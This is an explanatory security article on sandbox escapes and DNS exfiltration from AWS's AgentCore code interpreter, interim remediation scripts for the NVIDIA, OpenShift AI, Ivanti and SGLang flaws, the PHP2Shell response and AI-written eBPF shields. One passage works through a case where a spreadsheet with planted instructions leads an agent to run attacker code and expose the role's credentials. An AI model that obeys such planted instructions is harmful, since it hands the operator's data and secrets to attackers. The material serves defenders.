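VPC mode did not close the gap by itself. Gebala set up a private network with no route to the internet and found that code in the interpreter could still look up google.com. By default, a VPC uses an AWS DNS server that looks up any name, even if the network has no internet connection. AWS's *Prevent data exfiltration* explains that these lookups don't take the path that ordinary network firewalls inspect.

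In March, Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo advised administrators to move critical interpreters out of sandbox mode immediately and to filter their DNS lookups, The Hacker News reported. Since April, a company that moved its interpreters without filtering their lookups would have been less protected against DNS leaks than one that stayed in sandbox mode. AWS's *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check* describes an automatic compliance rule that might not have warned the company. The rule fails interpreters in public or sandbox mode, but it checks only the mode, not whether a VPC has a DNS firewall.

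A DNS firewall allows or blocks lookups by domain name. When Gebala repeated his test with a firewall that allowed only AWS's domain names, the lookup of google.com failed, but the connection to AgentCore's own service still worked. The basic firewall cost $0.60 per million lookups, so the price is probably less of an obstacle than the time needed to work out which names an agent needs.

The firewall covers only lookups that go through AWS's DNS server. Code could query a different server or connect directly to an IP address, so the operator has to restrict outgoing connections as well. AWS's sample design *Network architecture* offers enforcement and observation modes for the DNS firewall. The observation mode works like a web filter's log-only mode.

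Data can also leave through a permitted service. If the interpreter may write to any S3 bucket (a storage area), an attacker might be able to copy files into their own bucket. Gebala raised this possibility for sandbox mode but did not test it. In a VPC, the operator can block access to buckets outside the company's organisation by attaching a policy to the S3 connection.

In October 2026, AWS released a sandbox whose rules can depend on what an agent has already done. For example, according to Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), an operator can block web requests once the agent has read a file from a customer-data folder. The agent gets placeholders instead of configured access keys, and a gateway outside the sandbox inserts the real ones. These rules do not apply to files that the operator shares directly with the agent, and AWS's Marc Brooker acknowledges that a bug in the extra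 code could let an agent bypass the policy. The software is still a preview and runs only on Macs with Apple chips.

### How much an escape is worth

An AWS role is a set of permissions that a program can use. When a customer attaches a role to the interpreter, AWS supplies temporary credentials for that role. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that any code running in the interpreter can read these credentials, whatever the network mode.

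Sandbox mode therefore doesn't limit a role to S3. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* points out that someone who extracts the role's credentials can use them from another computer to reach services the sandbox couldn't. AWS told Sonrai that this too was expected behaviour and that customers were responsible for choosing suitable permissions.

Suppose an insurer's agent draws charts from spreadsheets that customers upload. In January 2026, when lookups could still get out, an attacker uploads a spreadsheet with planted instructions, and the agent runs the attacker's code. The broad role in the table has permissions that BeyondTrust and Unit 42 found in the default roles of AWS's starter toolkit, which sets up agents automatically. The minimal role follows AWS's example and can only read and write files in one bucket.

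| What the attacker could reach | Broad role | Minimal role |
|---|---|---|
| Other customers' spreadsheets in the agent's bucket | Read | Read and overwrite |
| Files in the insurer's other buckets | Read | Nothing |
| Customer records in DynamoDB, AWS's database | Read, change and delete | Nothing |
| Passwords and keys in AWS's secret store | All of them | Nothing |
| Other agents' memories | Read and alter | Nothing |
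| Other agents' program files | Copy | Nothing |

The same escape exposes one bucket with the minimal role, but with the broad role the insurer would have to replace all the stolen passwords, which might also open systems outside AWS. AWS told Unit 42 that the toolkit's automatically created roles "should never be used in a production system".

That could still be serious if the bucket holds every customer's spreadsheet. AWS's example doesn't let the code list the files, so the attacker would have to know or guess their names. Names such as "claim-1042" are easy to guess. The insurer could protect the originals from being overwritten by letting the code read from one folder and write only to another.

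The interpreter may not need a role. AWS's *Resource and session management* says the interpreter supports file uploads and downloads within a session. The insurer's application could upload one spreadsheet, download the chart and end the session. If each customer had a separate session, the attacker would find only the spreadsheet they had uploaded.

The role also mattered in two later flaws in the Python toolkit. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* reports that a specially written package name could run commands inside the interpreter. AWS's fix for CVE-2026-12530 was incomplete, and the remaining problem was assigned CVE-2026-16796. Neither flaw broke the virtual machine's isolation, and credentials were at risk only if the customer had attached a role. BeyondTrust advises customers not to attach one when the code doesn't need access to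 AWS.

### Testing isolation from the inside

Before testing, the operator needs a complete list of interpreters and their settings. Gebala found that AWS's listing command leaves out the built-in interpreter, so a script that relies on the command can miss an interpreter that an agent is using. The operator also needs to check the network mode, because an experimental deployment library that AWS documents uses public mode by default.

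The operator can then run a harmless script inside each interpreter, with the same role and network settings as in normal use. Each test should include something that ought to work and something that ought to fail:

| Test | Should work | Should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | A service the agent needs | An unrelated website |
| Outgoing connection | A service the agent needs | A website, by name and by numeric address |
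| Reading storage | A sample file in the agent's bucket | A dummy file in another bucket |
| Writing to storage | The agent's output folder | A test bucket in a separate account the company owns |

If everything fails, the script or the network may be broken. Gebala's first three attempts in VPC mode timed out because his own settings blocked traffic the interpreter needed.

DNS lookups need a separate test because a lookup can succeed even when the connection fails. In BeyondTrust's first experiment, the command inside the sandbox seemed to fail, but the lookup had reached an outside server. In a VPC, the operator can also check the DNS logs to see which names the interpreter queried.

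The role's permissions need a separate check. If code in sandbox mode fails to read a dummy password from the secret store, the network may be blocking the request while the role still permits access to every password in the store. The operator therefore has to read the role's list of permissions or try the same request with that role from a machine that can reach the store.

A test can also show whether anyone would notice an attack. Sonrai found that AWS doesn't log calls to the interpreter by default, so the operator should turn this logging on before checking whether the forbidden attempts raise an alert.

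AWS recommends repeating such tests regularly. Between November 2025 and April 2026, it deployed a fix to sandbox mode, withdrew the fix and later blocked the lookups again, without customers installing anything. A scheduled test could alert the operator when a lookup that previously failed starts to work.

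## Scripts and configuration changes issued before the fix

AWS could change sandbox mode for every AgentCore customer at once. A company whose customers run its software on their own machines has to ask each of them to make the change, usually by publishing a list of commands or a small program called a remediation script. The script changes settings, files or components on an affected machine so that attackers can't exploit the vulnerability. Despite the name, most remediation scripts only mitigate the vulnerability, because they leave the faulty code on the machine.

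### The steps of a remediation script

In this example, an invented model server has an optional component that makes image previews, and the component has a flaw in every version before 2.5:

```
if the server is not installed, or its version is 2.5 or later
    report "not affected" and stop

save a copy of the settings file
note the server's version and the date

set "previews" to "off" in the settings file
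restart the server

if the server fails to answer an ordinary request
   or the preview component still answers
    restore the saved settings file
    restart the server
    report "FAILED: change undone, still vulnerable"
otherwise
    report "previews are off"
```

The script first checks whether a machine needs the change and skips it if not. After making the change, the script tests that the server still works and that the component is off. Rereading the settings file would be a weaker test, because the server may be taking its settings from somewhere else.

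Rollback restores the service but also the flaw. An operator who would rather have no server than a vulnerable one can have the script leave the server stopped and alert somebody. The saved file also goes out of date. Restoring it three weeks later will erase any changes colleagues have made since, so by then it is safer to reverse only the one setting.

### Switching off one component

NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives containers access to the host machine's graphics processors. While a container starts, the toolkit runs helper programs, called hooks, with full rights on that machine. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes CVE-2025-23266, a flaw with a severity score of 9.0 that let a malicious container take over a hook and then the whole machine. The danger was greatest at cloud companies that run several customers' containers on the same hardware, because one customer could have reached the others'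 data and models.

NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July 2025, when version 1.17.8 of the toolkit already contained the fix. Operators who could not upgrade immediately could set a flag that stops the toolkit from running the vulnerable hook.

Version 1.17.7 had a bug that made certain setups fail, so NVIDIA's *Release Notes* advised affected users to pin version 1.17.6 until the next release. Pinning a version stops ordinary updates from replacing it. The notes for the next release, 1.17.8, describe it as a bug-fix release and don't mention the vulnerability, so someone who read only those notes would have seen no urgent reason to remove the pin.

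Switching off the hook also disables CUDA Forward Compatibility. This feature lets a container built for a newer version of CUDA (NVIDIA's system for running programs on graphics processors) work with an older driver. Containers that already match the driver should run as before. An operator with old drivers and new containers would have to test the containers or update the drivers, which may be as much work as updating the toolkit.

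The same function was involved in an earlier flaw, CVE-2025-23359. In version 1.17.4, NVIDIA stopped loading the compatibility files from containers by default. Anyone who switched the old behaviour back on lost their protection against that flaw, according to its record in the public vulnerability database GCVE. Version 1.17.5 then restored the function through a new hook, the one that Wiz attacked. Operators who don't need the function therefore have a good reason to leave it off after upgrading.

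A script for this change should first check more than the version number. The flag applies to NVIDIA's "legacy mode", and NVIDIA first mentions the flag in its notes for version 1.17.5. Wiz reports that older versions are vulnerable only in a different mode, so adding the flag there would probably achieve nothing. The script also needs the right folder, because the instructions for the July flaw and the earlier one put the toolkit's settings file in differently named folders. A script that used the wrong folder could create a new file that the toolkit never reads, and then report success.

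An upgrade normally doesn't change such a settings file, so the flag should stay in place. With NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit across a cluster, the administrator supplies the flag as an argument when installing or upgrading, and could lose it by omitting the argument the next time.

Red Hat, which sells business versions of open-source software, was less satisfied with the workaround. Its *CVE-2025-23266* states that no available mitigation meets the company's standards for usability, deployment, applicability or stability. But its *CVE-2025-23267*, about a second toolkit flaw from the same bulletin, recommends switching off this hook. Tenable's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit < 1.17.8 Multiple Vulnerabilities (July 2025)* (2025) places the second flaw in a different hook, so Red Hat may have attached the workaround to the wrong flaw.

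### When another program reverses the change

OpenShift AI is Red Hat's platform for developing and running models on a cluster of machines. It included a role that let users start jobs anywhere in the cluster, and a "binding" that gave this role to every account that could log in. A data scientist with an ordinary account could start a job in a privileged part of the cluster and from there gain control of the whole cluster. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-10725* scores the flaw at 9.9. Three Red Hat employees found it, and MITRE's *CVE-2025-10725* (2025) dates the disclosure to 29 September 2025, ten days after their report.

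In its bug tracker, Red Hat recommended removing the binding and giving the right to start jobs only to people who needed it. By 6 October, according to The Hacker News (2025), the company had revised its public advice. For versions 2.19 and later, an administrator who could not install the update was to:

1. mark the binding so that OpenShift AI's controller stops managing it;
2. point the binding at a group that doesn't exist;
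3. delete the binding after installing the update.

Red Hat doesn't explain why the binding should stay until then, but the controller is the likely reason. Such controllers keep comparing a cluster's settings with the expected ones and restore whatever is missing. If an administrator deleted the binding, the controller could create it again, and the new copy would not have the mark. A script that checked one second after the deletion would have found the binding gone and reported success, so it would have needed to check again some minutes later.

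The revised procedure can also go wrong. Red Hat's command for the first step contains a stray backslash, which also appears in MITRE's record and probably makes the command fail. An administrator who pastes both commands might miss the error, see the second command succeed, and be left with a binding that the controller can still restore. A script should stop at the first step that fails. Red Hat also warns that the group in the second step must not exist, since its members would receive the permissions.

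While the binding applies to nobody, ordinary users can no longer start jobs through it, so an administrator has to grant each user that right. Users of version 2.16 could remove Kueue, the component that queues jobs, entirely instead of upgrading. In the later versions, the upgrade should not undo the change, because the mark stops the controller from modifying the binding. For the same reason, the upgrade may also fail to remove the altered binding, which would explain the third step.

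Ivanti's case doesn't involve AI, but it shows more clearly what happens when a vendor releases a temporary change before the permanent fix. Companies use Ivanti's Endpoint Manager Mobile (EPMM) to manage their employees' phones. In late January 2026, Ivanti disclosed two EPMM flaws that attackers were already using. Decipher's *Ivanti Discloses Exploited Critical EPMM Flaws* (2026) lists both with a severity score of 9.8. Ivanti had no fixed version yet, so it published two temporary packages, each for a different set of versions. GCVE's *Ivanti EPMM* reproduces the advisory, in which Ivanti said that installing a package required no downtime and that it knew of no features that would stop working.

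However, Ivanti warned that its package "does not survive a version upgrade" and that customers would have to reinstall it after upgrading, until version 12.8.0.0 brought the permanent fix. An unofficial tracker, *What is Ivanti Endpoint Manager Mobile (EPMM)?*, reports that the package replaced the vulnerable scripts with new program files. If so, the upgrade presumably put the vulnerable scripts back. A customer who moved from 12.5.0.0 to 12.7.0.0 in February would have lost the protection until they reinstalled the package. Ivanti made two packages for different versions, so a customer who moved from 12.6.0.0 to 12.6.1.0 would have had to install the other one.

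The tracker dates the release of 12.8.0.0 to the first quarter of 2026, so customers had to remember the package for at most about two months. They could still forget it in that time, particularly if one employee installed the package and another did the upgrade. CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Endpoint Manager Mobile*, a government alert, repeated the warning.

Installing the package did not remove intruders, just as upgrading LiteLLM would not have removed the attackers' login key. Hackread's *Ivanti Issues Urgent Fix for Critical Zero-Day Flaws Under Active Attack* quotes Harris, of the security company watchTowr, as saying that organisations with vulnerable systems on the internet "must consider them compromised". CERT-EU (2026), which handles security incidents for the EU's institutions, advised securing forensic evidence as well as installing the package. It makes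 sense to secure the evidence first, since a script that replaces files can destroy traces of an attack. The copy a script saves for rollback does not preserve enough evidence, because it contains only the files the script is about to change.

### Changing the source code by hand

For much of 2026, the developers of the inference server SGLang offered operators neither a fixed version nor an interim script. Orca Security reported two critical flaws on 4 February. Both let an unauthenticated attacker run code because SGLang, like LMCache, decoded pickled data unsafely. CERT/CC tried to reach the developers and asked CISA for help, but had received no reply when the flaws became public on 12 March.

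Christopher Cullen of CERT/CC therefore wrote a patch himself. The developers had not adopted it, and Orca suggested that users make similar changes by hand. The first change made one vulnerable port accept connections only from the same machine. The second decoded messages with MessagePack but fell back to pickle if that failed, so that older components could still communicate. If an attacker sent a pickle message, MessagePack would fail to decode it and the program would then decode it with pickle. Orca concluded that the first change stopped remote attacks but the second alone did not.

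Many operators didn't need either change, because SGLang was open to these two attacks only if they had switched on multimodal generation (such as image generation) or a feature that splits work between machines. Leaving unused features off is easier than editing code, and it also protects against unreported flaws in those features.

More flaws followed through the spring and summer:

| Made public | What operators were to do | Fixed version |
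|---|---|---|
| 12 March (three flaws) | Restrict network access | 0.5.10 |
| 20 April (one flaw) | Replace one function call in the code | 0.5.11 |
| 18 May (three flaws) | Restrict network access | None named in May |
| 16 July (one flaw) | Restrict access and change a default in the code | None named in July |
| 30 July (six flaws) | The same, and switch off unused endpoints | None named in July |

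The April flaw, CVE-2026-5760, let a malicious model file run code on the server. Model files include a template for arranging text before the model processes it, and SGLang filled in this template without restricting what the template could do. CERT/CC advised replacing the function that set up the template system with a sandboxed version from the same library. The other protection was to load models only from trusted sources. Firewall rules would have helped little because the operator downloads and loads the harmful file.

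The July advice for SGLang was to change the setting `SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC` from true to false in `environ.py`. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) gives no test results for this change and doesn't list what it might break. The setting's name looks like an environment variable, so operators may be able to set it when starting the server instead of editing the code, but they would have to confirm that this works. The flaw, CVE-2026-14890, also requires an optional backup subsystem, which operators can leave off if they don't use it.

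CERT/CC repeated the advice two weeks later for six more flaws, but it can help with only some of them. One lets a stranger read the server's access keys if the operator has set only an administrator's key. Another lets a stranger copy the model if the operator has set no keys. Neither involves decoding a pickle, and setting both kinds of key should avoid the conditions that CERT/CC describes for these two flaws. A third flaw bypasses SGLang's filter for dangerous pickles, which was an incomplete denylist like the one in MS-Agent.

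Edits to source code are at least as fragile as Ivanti's package. Installing a new version of SGLang normally overwrites the edited file, and so does restarting a container from its original image. Until the developers release a fix, operators have to build the edit into their own image and reapply it to each new version, finding the right place again if the code has moved.

The spring's worst flaws now have fixes. CERT/CC added version 0.5.10 to its March note by 7 April, and Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists only versions before 0.5.11 as affected by the template flaw. It is less clear whether the July flaws have been fixed. A late-August copy of CERT/CC's note on CVE-2026-14890 still reported no patch, though the note may not have been updated since July. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15976* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists every version up to 0.5.15 as affected by one of the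 six, but 0.5.15 may only have been the newest version at the time, as with MS-Agent 1.6.0. SGLang's developers have begun replacing pickle with MessagePack throughout the program, so operators of later versions should look for that change in the code and keep the network restrictions until they find it.

### Scripts drafted by AI

Writing a remediation script involves reading the advisory, working out which setting matters, and testing the result on several kinds of machine. Two companies began selling AI help with this in 2026. Automox, whose software manages companies' computers, announced a service that drafts scripts (it calls them Worklets) for vulnerabilities without an immediate patch. Help Net Security's *Automox Mitigation Worklets cut endpoint exposure to unpatchable flaws* reports that people review and test each draft before customers can use it. Customers then choose which scripts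 to run, when, and on which machines.

Vicarius has a similar product, ScriptAI. According to SC Media's *Vicarius launches AI engine to write software flaw remediation scripts*, its scripts follow much the same steps as the pseudocode above, from an initial check to rollback. The company's researchers also review the scripts. A separate program that doesn't use a language model then determines whether each script has passed or failed.

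Automox says it has cut the time from disclosure to mitigation from days or weeks to minutes or hours. Vicarius says its process takes less than an hour, compared with weeks by hand. Both figures come from the companies' marketing. Automox says a script can reach its catalogue within hours of a disclosure, but customers are still exposed until they find, test and run it. It is unclear whether Vicarius's figure includes any wait for a human reviewer.

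Customers also need to know more than how quickly a script is written. Neither announcement includes figures for how many drafts the reviewers reject, how often an approved script breaks something, or how often an attack still works on a machine the service has marked as protected. The last figure matters most. A script written in ten minutes that changes the wrong settings file is worse than no script, because the operator believes the machine is protected and stops looking for another measure.

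Automox offers logs as evidence that a mitigation ran. Those logs would not have caught the problem with Red Hat's first recommendation, because the controller could reverse the deletion after it ran correctly. Vicarius checks the affected machine afterwards and gives customers a cryptographically signed record. The signature lets customers check that nobody has altered the record, but not that Vicarius tested for the right thing.

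### Risks of the script itself

A fake remediation script is an attractive way to attack a company because its administrators are expecting urgent instructions and will run the script with high privileges. Operators should get scripts from the vendor's own site, starting from an address they already know, and check the digital signature if there is one. Real instructions can also look suspicious: Ivanti's download addresses led to a support site named after MobileIron, the company that originally made EPMM. An administrator who noticed the unfamiliar name would have been right to check it against the advisory.

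Remediation scripts usually need administrator or root rights, and large companies send them out from a central system that has those rights on every machine. A mistake in a script can therefore break thousands of machines in a few minutes, and an attacker who takes over the central system can run anything on all of them. Operators usually test a script on one machine, then on a small group, before running it on the rest. When attackers move as quickly as they did against Langflow, operators have to finish these stages within hours. In the meantime, they can block access to the vulnerable part if a firewall rule can do so.

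Scripts also tend to miss some machines. A few are switched off when the script runs, and others start later from an old image without the change. Suppose a cloud company has 400 machines and its script for the NVIDIA flaw succeeds on 97% of them, leaving 12 vulnerable. If the company places each new container on a machine at random, a malicious customer who starts 50 containers has a 78% chance of landing on at least one of the 12. Wiz points out that it doesn't matter whether the machines face the internet, because the attack arrives inside the container. Wiz advises starting with the machines most likely to run containers from untrusted sources. The company could also stop placing outsiders' containers on any machine that has not yet reported success.

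Scanners that rely on version numbers keep reporting a machine as vulnerable after the script has worked, as they do after a virtual patch. Tenable's check for the NVIDIA flaws works this way. An operator should not dismiss its result as a false alarm, because the same check covers both toolkit flaws and switching off the hook may not fix the second. The operator should record an exception for CVE-2025-23266 alone, support it with a test confirming that the hook is off, and give it an expiry date so that the upgrade to 1.17.8 is not forgotten.

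## PHP2Shell and Shirudo: temporary protection written by AI

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites, released fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with AI's help. Either flaw could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that the flaws, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619, affect every PHP installation that answers web requests. Both score 9.2, and together they are called PHP2Shell. A month later Cisco and OpenAI announced Shirudo, a project in which AI agents write temporary protection against flaws like these.

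Both flaws come from the way PHP stops a request that uses too much memory. OVHcloud's *php2shell* explains that PHP jumps to the end of the request and cleans up before the same process takes the next one. If the jump comes while PHP is still preparing the request, PHP cleans up half-finished data and can corrupt its own memory (CVE-2026-109618). The clean-up can also leave data behind for the next visitor's request to pick up (CVE-2026-109619).

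### From a warning in 2024 to a leak

PHP's developers had seen signs of the memory problem two years earlier. According to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない*, nobody had demonstrated an attack then, the proposed fixes risked breaking existing programs, and the security team could not agree on one. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development and has one full-time employee, has since called the delay a structural failure.

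AI made it easier to turn the weakness into an attack. Researchers at Wiz, quoted by Scripps News, said one person with AI models had done in a week what would have taken a world-class team months. But a human at the security company Calif still decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004, the consultant Daniel Card said in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*.

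The dates below come from @IT, Fastly's *PHP2Shell* and Hacktron's *PHP2Shell*, with times in UTC:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif reports a working attack, and OpenAI independently identifies the same cause |
| 24 August | Wiz reports another attack route |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports another attack route |
| 17 October | AWS records an attempted attack on a decoy server |
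| 20 October, about 15:00 | The CVE numbers appear online |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after the flaws |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The security company Chainguard publishes software images containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fixed versions, a day earlier than planned |

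Chainguard's early release probably helped attackers more than the leaked numbers did. Anyone could compare its images with the old version and see what had changed, over six hours before most operators had anything to install. The attempt on 17 October suggests somebody may have known of the attack before the leak. But the foundation's director said she knew of no reported exploitation before the fix, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*.

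The same article reports that nearly 73% of PHP installations were running versions that the project no longer supported. Some of these could still get a fix, because some Linux distributors maintain old versions themselves and PHP published minimal source changes for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1. OVHcloud, a French hosting company, wrote its own fixes for eight older versions. But customers on shared servers couldn't replace the server's copy of PHP themselves, so they had to wait for the host.

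### Filtering an attack that has no fixed text

The narrow Langflow rule could match a field named `data`. Fastly explains that PHP2Shell has no such string to match, because the attacker only has to make a request fail at the wrong moment, for example by uploading a file of a carefully chosen size. An operator could block all uploads, but many websites need them.

Filter providers therefore looked for less direct signs. Cloudflare (2026) switched on default rules before the flaws became public. These rules examined the server's responses as well as the requests, so they could also block exposed data before it reached an attacker. Cloudflare's customers, including those on free plans, got this protection automatically, while Fastly's customers had to opt in to its rule.

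Akamai, another large provider, first set its rule only to raise alerts, then switched it to blocking in less than four hours, according to its employee Jasper Chik. Chik's *A Defense-in-Depth Response to PHP2Shell* gives no figures for attacks missed or genuine visitors blocked.

Some of the detection advice was wrong. Fastly checked two patterns that people were sharing as signs of PHP2Shell and found that 98.6% and 99.9% of the matching requests came from attacks on a different flaw, React2Shell. A company relying on those patterns would have seen its filter block many attacks and could easily have concluded that it was safe from PHP2Shell. Filters also cannot reliably detect whether an attack has succeeded, because successful and failed attempts can both crash the PHP process. Operators have to check the server's own logs for crashes and unexpected outgoing connections.

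Six days after the fix, Cloudflare (2026) invited outside researchers to try to bypass its PHP protections. This was a sensible precaution because the rules had been written in a hurry and the attack had several known routes.

### Settings that closed some of the routes

Operators could also change PHP's settings. For the memory-corruption flaw, Hacktron lists PHP's advice to remove its built-in memory limit and restrict the size of requests at the proxy instead. PHP makes the dangerous jump when a request reaches the memory limit, so removing the limit removes that trigger. But a single request can then use far more of the machine's memory, and replacing the limit with an operating-system limit on each process can trigger the same flaw. TechRadar's *PHP releases emergency fixes* mentions limits on the whole container to protect the rest of the system.

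For the leftover-data flaw, PHP advised turning off upload progress tracking. Where performance allowed, operators could also restart each PHP process after a single request, so that no later request could pick up old data. @IT reports that JPCERT/CC, Japan's computer emergency response centre, warned that such mitigations address only particular attack routes.

PHP disclosed another flaw in upload tracking on 23 October, and its fix was among the 18 that Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* described in November. An operator who had updated PHP but left upload tracking off would probably have been protected in the meantime.

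### Taking the website offline

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to consider taking offline any system they could not fix right away. The FBI gave similar advice, according to The Korea Times' *Rush to patch software flaw that could impact 70% of websites worldwide*, and Japan's prime minister called temporary suspension an effective way to reduce risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* reports that CERT-EU suggested isolating applications from public networks.

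Many organisations did so. Scripps News reports that nearly three dozen British government services were unavailable the day after the fix came out, and four more were partly unavailable. Government websites in France, Denmark, Finland and the Netherlands went down for a time. The airline ANA, the railway operator JR West and the bank MUFG suspended some pages and services, and the Wikimedia Foundation took down some of its systems. Australia's cyber security agency took down the website that carried its advice on the flaws.

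There seems to be no published estimate of the financial cost. Tom's Hardware says websites were down for hours or days. The British government said the work affected no large, critical public services. Finland's government website was still missing some content after the disruption ended.

Unlike a filter, switching a server off works against attack routes nobody has discovered yet, but it also takes the whole service offline. A museum can easily do without its website for a day, while a clinic whose patients book appointments online may do more harm by closing the page than by keeping it up behind a filter for two hours.

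By mid-November some experts considered the threat overblown. ITPro reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly on Palo Alto Networks firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. An attacker needed to know the exact version and build of PHP on the server, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. But operators had already patched, filtered and unplugged a great many servers by the time the break-ins were counted, so the low number does not show that the shutdowns were unnecessary.

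Check Point also found attackers using PHP2Shell against its own security gateways from 30 October, in some cases to install backdoors. Owners may not have known that such devices contained PHP.

### Whether to patch first

After PHP released the fix, Joseph Perry of the consulting firm Arcova told IT Brew that professionals should patch instead of setting up a compensating control (*Massive PHP flaw highlights cybersecurity challenges in the AI era*). The update was small for supported versions, and designing a filter rule takes time that an administrator could spend installing it. The rule may also fail, and the administrator may not come back to patch a server that now seems safe.

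Chik argues that patching alone can't close the exposure window, because important systems stay vulnerable while a company tests the new version. His employer sells the filters and network controls he recommends, but the argument is sound. Nobody could have followed Perry's advice before 14:00 on 21 October, and even then it wasn't simple for anyone on PHP 5.6.

Much of the disagreement disappears when the temporary measure takes the operator no time. Cloudflare's customers had their filter rules whether or not they patched that afternoon. An operator who would have had to build protection from scratch but had a tested package ready was better off installing the package and restarting every PHP process to stop the old code running. Operators who expected testing to take days needed temporary protection, which Shirudo is meant to provide.

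### What an eBPF program can see and stop

Shirudo (Japanese for "shield") works on the server itself, mainly through eBPF, a technology for running small programs inside the Linux kernel. Ordinary programs must go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. An administrator can attach an eBPF program to a hook, a point where the kernel handles such a request. Each time a process reaches the hook, the kernel runs the eBPF program, which can check which process made the request and what it is for. At some hooks the eBPF program can only record the request, but at others it can block the request before the kernel acts.

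If an attacker uses PHP2Shell to take over a PHP process and tries to start a command shell, an eBPF program could block the attempt by preventing PHP from starting any other program. This would also break a website that uses a separate program to resize photographs. OpenAI acknowledges that an exploit and a legitimate request may rely on the same Linux operation. A good shield therefore has to detect a detail unique to the attack.

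Sometimes that detail never reaches the kernel. If the attacker only reads a password already in the PHP process's memory and sends it back in an ordinary web page, every request to the kernel may look normal. John Fastabend, an engineer at Cisco's subsidiary Isovalent and one of Shirudo's authors, said his team often finds vulnerabilities with no suitable place in the kernel to attach a shield, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Cisco Release Open-Source Tool to Shield Unpatched Linux Systems*.

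For such cases, Shirudo can also change an application's bytecode, the intermediate instructions that programs in languages such as Java are compiled into, according to Linuxiac's *Cisco and OpenAI Unveil Shirudo, an eBPF-Based Linux Security Platform*. This goes beyond the usual meaning of "virtual patch" because it alters the running program, but not its source code.

### From a disclosure to a running shield

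The developers intend AI agents to do most of the work on a shield, with people deciding what to deploy:

1. An agent studies a published vulnerability or a suspected one and works out what an attack has to do.
2. It writes a small program that blocks that step.
3. It tests the program against the exploit and against normal work.
4. The operator watches how the shield would affect real applications before letting it block anything.
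5. Someone with an authorised key signs the approved shield.
6. The server checks the signature, and the kernel's verifier checks any eBPF program against its safety rules.
7. A security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), keeps a record of each shield that the server loads or removes.

Borkmann and Fastabend (2026) say they deliberately left a special configuration language out of *shirudo* because AI agents work better with code directly. This gives an agent more freedom, but the person who approves a shield must understand a program instead of a short list of settings.

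Steps 6 and 7 protect against tampering and unsafe code but, like Vicarius's signed records, can't show that the protection works.

Signing still matters because Linux's permissions for eBPF are broad. Patel, Buhl-Nielsen and Kogias warn in *KrakenGuard* that a malicious process with these permissions can spy on sensitive activity or disrupt the system. In *Cisco and OpenAI Launch Shirudo for Linux Runtime Security*, Cruzado advises companies to decide in advance who reviews shields, who holds the signing key and who approves deployment.

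### The tests on Java4Shell and PHP2Shell

OpenAI describes one test involving Java4Shell, a critical flaw in OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java. An attacker exploits the flaw by sending harmful data to Java's decoder for Base64, a way of writing binary data as text. OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote a shield that checks the data before Java decodes it. The team attached the shield to a running copy of Elasticsearch, a search program, and then tried the attack. The shield rejected the data, and Elasticsearch kept running without a restart.

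The result shows that an AI-written shield can protect a live program. It provides less evidence about eBPF, because this shield consisted of Java bytecode, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI, Cisco free Linux shield could mean trouble for cybersec start-ups*. The result also comes from a single controlled test by the people who built Shirudo. Isovalent said only that the mitigation "appears to be effective".

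Much less information is available for PHP2Shell. According to a company statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Cisco partner to fight AI bug avalanche*, Shirudo wrote code that detected and blocked attempts to exploit both Java4Shell and PHP2Shell. OpenAI's announcement gives no details of a PHP test, so it is unclear which attack routes the code blocked, on which versions of PHP, and whether websites could still accept uploads while it was running.

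Shirudo could not have helped many operators in October even if it had been available. It is still a pre-release project, and production use requires a TPM 2.0 chip and a Linux kernel modified for Shirudo. Changing the kernel normally requires a restart, so a company that wants to avoid restarting machines during an emergency has to make the change beforehand. Cruzado also reports that the networking part of Cilium, software that many companies use to connect their containers, won't start on a machine where Shirudo is enforcing its controls. Two security monitoring tools, Tetragon and Falco, have similar conflicts.

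OpenAI hopes that tested shields will eventually come out alongside vulnerability disclosures, but the timing would need care. Cloudflare could deploy its PHP rules early because they ran on its own network, where attackers could not read them. A shield, though, has to reach every customer's machine, and it shows fairly precisely where the flaw is. A vendor that sent one out a day before the fix could give attackers the same kind of help that Chainguard's images did.

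### Writing filter rules without putting a model in the traffic

AI can write network filter rules in much the same way. The model drafts a rule in advance, somebody tests it, and ordinary software applies it to live requests. Having a model check every request would be slower and more expensive, and an attacker could put text in the request to mislead it, as in the MS-Agent case. A fixed rule also produces the same result each time, which makes mistakes easier to reproduce. Shirudo has this advantage too, since a finished shield runs without a model.

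Defenders can also use models to test the rules before criminals attack them. Cloudflare's *We tested our own WAF with frontier AI models* (2026) describes a tester that changed each request based on what the filter had just blocked or let through. The company ran it on six categories of attack, in a test environment separate from live traffic, and found gaps worth fixing that a fixed list of old attacks might have missed.

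| | Network filter rule | Shirudo shield |
|---|---|---|
| What it inspects | Requests and sometimes responses | What programs ask the kernel to do, or data inside an application |
| What it needs beforehand | All traffic passing through the filter | A modified kernel and a TPM chip |
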